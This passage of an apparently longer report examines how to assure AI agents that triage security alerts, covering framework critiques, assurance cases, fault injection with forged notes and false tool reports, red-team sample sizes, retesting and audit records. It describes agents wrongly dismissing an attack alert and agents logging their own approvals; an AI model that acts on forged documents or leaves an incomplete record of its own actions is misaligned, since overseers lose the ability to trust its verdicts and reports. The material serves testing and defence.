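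None of these proofs would have prevented the failure in the case, because the agents had permission to search, read the note and close the alert. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and across components, so checks on individual actions are not enough. Yes-or-no evidence can also be wrong if the permission list is incomplete, as it was for Cline's agent, which shared a cache with the release process. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no certification where possible, but they consider it ill-defined for a whole system built on a language model, because the model's output varies and its information about the world is incomplete.

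An organisation can turn part of the statistical question into a yes-or-no question by blocking agents from closing alerts on its most important servers. The settings would then prove that no agent could have dismissed the accounting-server alert, but analysts would have more work.

### Poor design or poor application

Some researchers blame the frameworks themselves. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's Cyber Institute at West Point argue that existing governance was designed for human decision-makers or for narrow tools under direct supervision. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) similarly argue in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that current rules assume humans remain central to decisions.

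In the West Point paper, Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit" in which several gaps reinforce one another. Operators distrust agents that are unreliable and insecure, so organisations delay adopting them. Regulators then lack the experience to write good rules, while attackers adopt the same technology and pressure defenders to deploy agents anyway. Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that fixing one gap at a time will not be enough.

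The link between distrust and delay looks weak in ordinary security operations centres, where agents have already investigated millions of alerts, but regulators have received few measured miss rates from that work. The paper is based on three months of weekly discussions among experts, mainly from a military perspective. The team did not apply any framework to a working system, so its findings are informed judgement and can't show how often a framework fails.

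Defenders of the frameworks can argue that they are general on purpose and that assessors should supply the details. Dotterrer and colleagues partly agree, calling NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI regulation good starting points. An assessor could use NIST's framework to demand a test of the whole pipeline with a missing log and an outdated note. The assessor could also adopt suggestions from *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), such as stating which changes require a new validation and considering shared causes of failure before combining evidence.

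This defence works for what an assessor already knows how to measure, but less well for combining the results, because there is no settled method for doing that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the central problem as turning evidence about components into defensible claims about a system. Published tests may also be a poor guide to real operations. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 175 used simulated environments and 54 used real ones. Two careful assessors could fill in the same framework differently, and a customer would have trouble comparing their conclusions.

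Another reply is that guidance for agents is coming, including NIST's drafts. Booth's posts on agent identity cover authentication and authorisation, which an assessor can check with yes-or-no questions. This work should help with stolen permissions and with attacks that older catalogues leave out.

It would have helped much less in the traced case, because no one attacked the AI system. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include validating the monitors that watch an agent, but the broken sensor was watching a server. The drafts may improve before they become final, but so far the guidance is most advanced on identity, permissions and attacks, and least on how to show that an agent's verdicts are reliable.

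The strongest objection is that poor application of the frameworks may explain more failures than poor design. ISO/IEC 27001 already includes logging, so a diligent auditor could have asked what happens when a log source stops sending data. Mirto and colleagues add that engineers have long had methods for dealing with stale information and faulty components, including fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a part to observe the effect. A tester who switched off the sensor might have discovered that the agents still closed alerts.

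The outdated backup note is a less clear case. Mirto and colleagues observe that text can act as an interface between parts of an agent system without any formal specification, and can change unnoticed. The note was such an interface, because one sentence in it determined whether an alert stayed open. A good auditor might ask about it, but methods for checking software interfaces would not necessarily lead them to examine a sentence in a knowledge base.

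Better application would therefore probably have caught the silent sensor and might have caught the note, but it would not necessarily have fixed the review step. An organisation that faithfully followed the six agencies' advice on approval by several agents could still have given both agents the same note. Design and application each explain part of the outcome in this case, but no study has yet measured which causes more failures overall.

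## Testing the whole system

To support a claim such as "this system dismisses fewer than 1% of attacks", an organisation has to run attacks through the complete pipeline, including runs where a log is missing or a note is out of date. It then has to show that the results apply to its own network and still hold after the next change.

### An assurance case for the reference pipeline

An assurance case sets out the claim, evidence and argument in one document. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), safety cases with this structure are central to safety-critical engineering. The people who write a safety case split its top claim into sub-claims they can test, and state what each one assumes.

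"Fewer than 1% of attacks" is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a top claim name the system and model versions, the tools and the operating conditions. For the reference pipeline, it might be:

*In the listed versions, the pipeline dismisses fewer than 1% of the attacks that raise an alert on the organisation's servers and cloud accounts, and escalates at most 10% of harmless alerts.*

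The limit on harmless alerts is needed because a program could otherwise avoid missing attacks by escalating every alert. The claim does not cover attacks that raise no alert, so the organisation has to test its detectors separately.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline misses fewer than 1% of attacks when everything works | Test attacks run through the whole pipeline | The test attacks resemble real ones |
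| It escalates when evidence is missing | The same attacks with a log source withheld | The tester withheld the sources that fail in practice |
| One false document or tool report does not close an alert | The same attacks with false information added | An attacker cannot corrupt several sources at once |
| Reviewers catch the investigating agent's mistakes | Planted errors | Reviewers work as carefully on other days |
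| The tested system is the one in use | Fingerprints of the model, instructions, tools and settings | Suppliers disclose every change |

The argument has to explain why evidence from a test supports a claim about daily use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that, for AI agents, this step is the weakest. It found no support for broad claims about a whole system's behaviour, but claims limited to one role under stated conditions could hold if testing methods mature.

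Several pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. If the supplier and the organisation both test with the same public attack scripts, the second test adds less evidence than it seems to. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* makes the general point that diverse evidence need not be independent.

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system is fairly stable and that people manage its changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an assurance case for agents should also track changed assumptions and the events that invalidate the case. For example, the third sub-claim would need another look as soon as a partner company gained write access to the knowledge base.

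### Breaking one part at a time

Fault injection for a complete system became well known through Netflix, whose engineers deliberately caused failures in running services, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) recounts. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, adapted the idea to agents that use tools:

1. The agent carries out a task normally, and the test software records every tool response.
2. The agent repeats the task with the same responses, except for one that the software alters.
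3. The tester compares the two runs and finds where they diverge.
4. If the agent fails, the developer tries a remedy and runs the identical fault again.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The agents handled timeouts correctly in 8.6 of 10 scenarios on average, but empty results in only 4.2. Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10. No remedy helped much with outdated data, which produces no error message to trigger a retry. The scenarios covered general subjects, and the researchers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, so a security agent may score differently.

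The same method can test the reference pipeline for each of the main failures:

| Failure | What the tester does | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing log | Withholds one log source during an attack | The rise in missed attacks, and how often the agent reports the gap |
| False document | Adds one plausible forged note to the knowledge base | How often the system retrieves the note, and how often it then closes the alert |
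| False assurance from a tool | Makes a tool report a protection that does not exist | How often the agent checks the report before relying on it |
| Shared error | Gives the same false input to one agent, then to both | How much protection the second agent loses when it shares the error |
| Wrong verdict | Labels some test attacks "benign" before analysts see them | The share of wrong dismissals that analysts reverse |

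These tests should not create real gaps in the organisation's defences. The tester can hide a log from the agents while the SIEM keeps collecting it, and put the forged note in a copy of the knowledge base.

The shared-error test is informative only if both versions are run. If the pipeline misses 3 of 100 attacks when only the investigating agent receives the false input, but 17 when both agents do, the reviewing agent depends heavily on having its own evidence. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams on general tasks. Under communication faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. The flat teams did better mainly when the evidence could still reach the later agents by another route.

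Testers also need to know the right answer in advance, because many failures look like normal operation. In the same study, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate signal, and the figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

The test of human reviewers can follow the design of Microsoft's trial, including a comparison group that sees no verdicts. The planted errors should be rare, because analysts who expect many of them will check more carefully than usual.

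The results of the fault tests feed into the top claim through the frequency of each fault. Suppose the pipeline misses 0.5% of attacks when all logs are present and 40% when an important one is missing, which happens 2% of the time. The overall miss rate is:

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.3%

A test with complete logs would support the 1% claim, but the claim would be false in daily use. Testing one fault at a time may not be enough either, because the accounting-server dismissal involved both an outdated note and a silent sensor. AgentCheck injects only single faults, but five kinds of fault give ten possible pairs.

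### How many attacks a test needs

The calculation that gave 59 attacks for a 5% miss rate also works for a 1% limit. At 95% confidence, 0.99^n must be at most 0.05, so the number of independent attacks is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

This rounds up to 299 attacks without a miss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number for a 1% rate of harmful answers. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* shows that 100 clean results give only 63.2% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would require 2,995 attacks.

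A test that allows no misses is also hard for a good system to pass. The tester can allow one or two, but has to choose the limit before starting:

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

A failed test doesn't disprove the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. After one miss in 299 trials, the true rate could still be well below 1%, or as high as about 1.6%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, uses "inconclusive" as a third verdict for such cases.

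Collecting the attacks from ordinary work would take far too long. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, 299 attacks require about 299,000 labelled alerts. At 30 minutes per alert, labelling them would take one analyst about 75 years. At the Illinois facility's rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about three million alerts. They therefore have to seed attacks, by carrying them out deliberately and adding the resulting alerts to the queue. Chakraborty and colleagues generated their test logs by running attacks on real Linux and Azure systems. They adapted some of these attacks from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that each reproduce one attack technique.

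The attacks also have to be independent. In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, so they provide much less evidence than 225 different attacks would. A rough correction is to divide the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variants of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten attack scripts, 30 variants of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 attacks provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones.

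Published triage tests are often much smaller. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used two sets of alerts, one with 50 attacks and one with five. A system that caught all five could still have a miss rate of 45%. Begimher and colleagues simulated 475 attacks, which would be enough to support the 1% claim, but their agent missed about 14.

### When to test again

A model's name doesn't identify the tested system precisely enough. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models twice on an investigation exercise that uses Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Between the two tests, the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check. All three models scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower the second time, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers can't say whether the verification, a change at the provider or something else caused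 the drop. A security team that had recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not have known to test again.

How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, fallback model, provider setting or agent instructions | All seeded attacks and fault tests |
| New document feed, bulk import, retrieval method or group of editors | The false-document test, and attacks for which retrieval now returns something different |
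| One edited note | Attacks for which the system retrieves that note |
| New tool version, tool description or log format | Attacks that use the tool, with and without faults |
| Permission to close new kinds of alert | A full set of seeded attacks of those kinds |
| Permission to take a new action | The check for dangerous combinations of abilities, and tests of wrongful actions |
| Loss of access to a log | The missing-log test for that source |
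| A new agent in the team | Tests of the whole team |

The last row follows a rule that Richard and colleagues take from the Gradient Institute's report.

To deal with unannounced changes, Richard and colleagues suggest giving evidence an expiry date and running a frozen copy of the tested system on a sample of the live system's inputs. If their outputs start to differ, the organisation tests again. A small set of seeded attacks can also help detect changes. If the miss rate rises to 10%, a run of 30 attacks has a 96% chance of including at least one miss, but if it rises to only 2%, the chance is 45%. A single miss should trigger a larger test, because even an unchanged system with a 0.5% miss rate would produce at least one miss in 14% of runs.

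### What a decision record has to contain

To know which tests to repeat and which past verdicts to reopen, the organisation needs a record of what each verdict relied on. For the accounting-server dismissal, the record should include:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings
- the exact text of the backup note, with its author, date and expiry
- each search, whether it succeeded, and how many records it matched and returned
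- the evidence that supported the verdict, kept separate from documents the agent merely retrieved
- every agent or person that passed on the authority to close the alert, and the rule that allowed it
- confirmation from the SIEM that the alert was closed
- links to the records of the other agents, and a seal that reveals later changes

Several of these items come from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). It calls for recording the full chain of delegation because the name of the last agent doesn't show who authorised the action. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) adds a record of which decisions depend on a fact that has since changed. When staff moved the backup job, the team could have used that record to find every dismissal that relied on the old note.

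The system should store the agent's search results, because the agent's citations are not a sufficient record. In APTInvestBench, Wang and colleagues found that models properly cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0% of the provable attack actions, although they had retrieved it for many more.

An agent should not be the only source for the record of its own actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that agents often log their own approvals, and recommends checking the log's coverage against a record that the agent doesn't write. For example, a team could compare the SIEM's list of closed alerts with the agents' decision records to find any alerts that were closed without a matching record.

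Investigators can also use the stored tool responses to rerun a case and look for the cause of a mistake. They could run the accounting-server case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, then do the same with the missing sensor records restored. The results would show how much the note and the missing records each affected the verdict, at least for the recorded version of the system.

No standard format for such records had been finished by late 2026. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but both were still drafts in November. When several organisations' agents handle the same alert, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent.

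### Whether results carry over to another network

A system can pass on one network and fail on another because the same attack can look different in each network's logs. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with one simulated ransomware attack in three log formats. The attack's five steps were mixed with six harmless events, three of which resembled attacks. The Elastic and Splunk formats both keep an event's details together, but they use different field names. Osquery puts a program and its network connection in separate rows that share an identifier.

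The researchers tested two simple programs and, as an additional check, Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many of the five steps each detected and attributed to the right program or computer.

| Log format | Basic program | Program that joins related rows | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Splunk | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| osquery | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The basic program still detected all five steps in the osquery logs, so a test that measured only detection would have missed its problem. Adding the ability to join rows fixed the problem, which shows that the logs contained the necessary evidence. Claude detected only one step in that format, but Barbieri and colleagues did not isolate the reason. One run on an 11-event attack is far too little to estimate how often models fail after such a change, but it shows that a perfect score in one log format may not carry over to another.

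Wang and colleagues provide broader evidence from 370 cases under seven logging conditions. Across four agent frameworks, they found a loss of support after changing the available logs, even when the records that proved an action stayed the same.

Scores on public data can also overstate how well a model will perform on a new network. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from the Splunk exercise without any logs or tools. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0%, compared with 93.9% when it could investigate. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% without tools and 88.4% with them. The exercise dates from 2017, so some models may have learned its answers in training. Testers can avoid this problem by carrying out a new attack on a private network, because no model will have seen the answers.

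An organisation can therefore reuse another's attack scripts but should run them on its own systems.

### Adaptive attackers, realism and cost

Attackers can learn what a fixed test contains and use different attacks. The 299-attack calculation covers only attacks like those in the test, so a system that passes could still fail every time against a new prompt injection. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the system has passed, so monitoring has to continue after the test.

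Testers can also adapt their attacks to the system's behaviour. In Kaur's example, a team of skilled testers can break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that it is weak fall by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if weak systems failed on one prompt in a thousand and strong ones half as often. But if the testers could break both kinds of system equally often, their failure would not change the odds. An assurance case should therefore have a separate sub-claim for adaptive attacks, with evidence from testers whose success rates on other systems are known.

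A second objection is that seeded attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones. Begimher and colleagues tried to avoid this by deriving their cases from 129 patterns in real incident records and replaying the attack actions in similar cloud environments, which preserves much of the surrounding noise. But incident records contain only activity that somebody noticed, so the quietest attacks are probably missing. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found fully real data in only 36% of papers.

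The mix of attacks in a test can determine the result. Suppose a system misses 0.5% of common attacks and 10% of unusual ones. If unusual attacks make up 2% of the test, the measured miss rate is about 0.7%. If they make up 10% of real attacks, the true miss rate is 1.45%. Testers should report each type separately, but showing a miss rate below 1% for each of ten types would take 2,990 attacks. Most organisations would have to accept a weaker claim for the rare types.

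Testing on this scale also favours large organisations because it is likely to need a lot of staff time. If preparing and checking each attack took two hours, 299 attacks would take one person about 15 weeks. Later tests would be cheaper because the team could reuse the scripts. Running the models would probably cost much less than the staff time. In Kassianik and colleagues' main comparison, 93 investigations cost between about $29 and $72 per model, including paid lookups. At that rate, 299 would cost roughly $90 to $230.

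Shared attack libraries and open-source tools such as AgentCheck reduce this work, and a supplier could run the attacks on each customer's network as part of the contract. A small organisation could also make the weaker claim of a 5% limit, which requires 59 attacks, or about three weeks of work under the same assumption.
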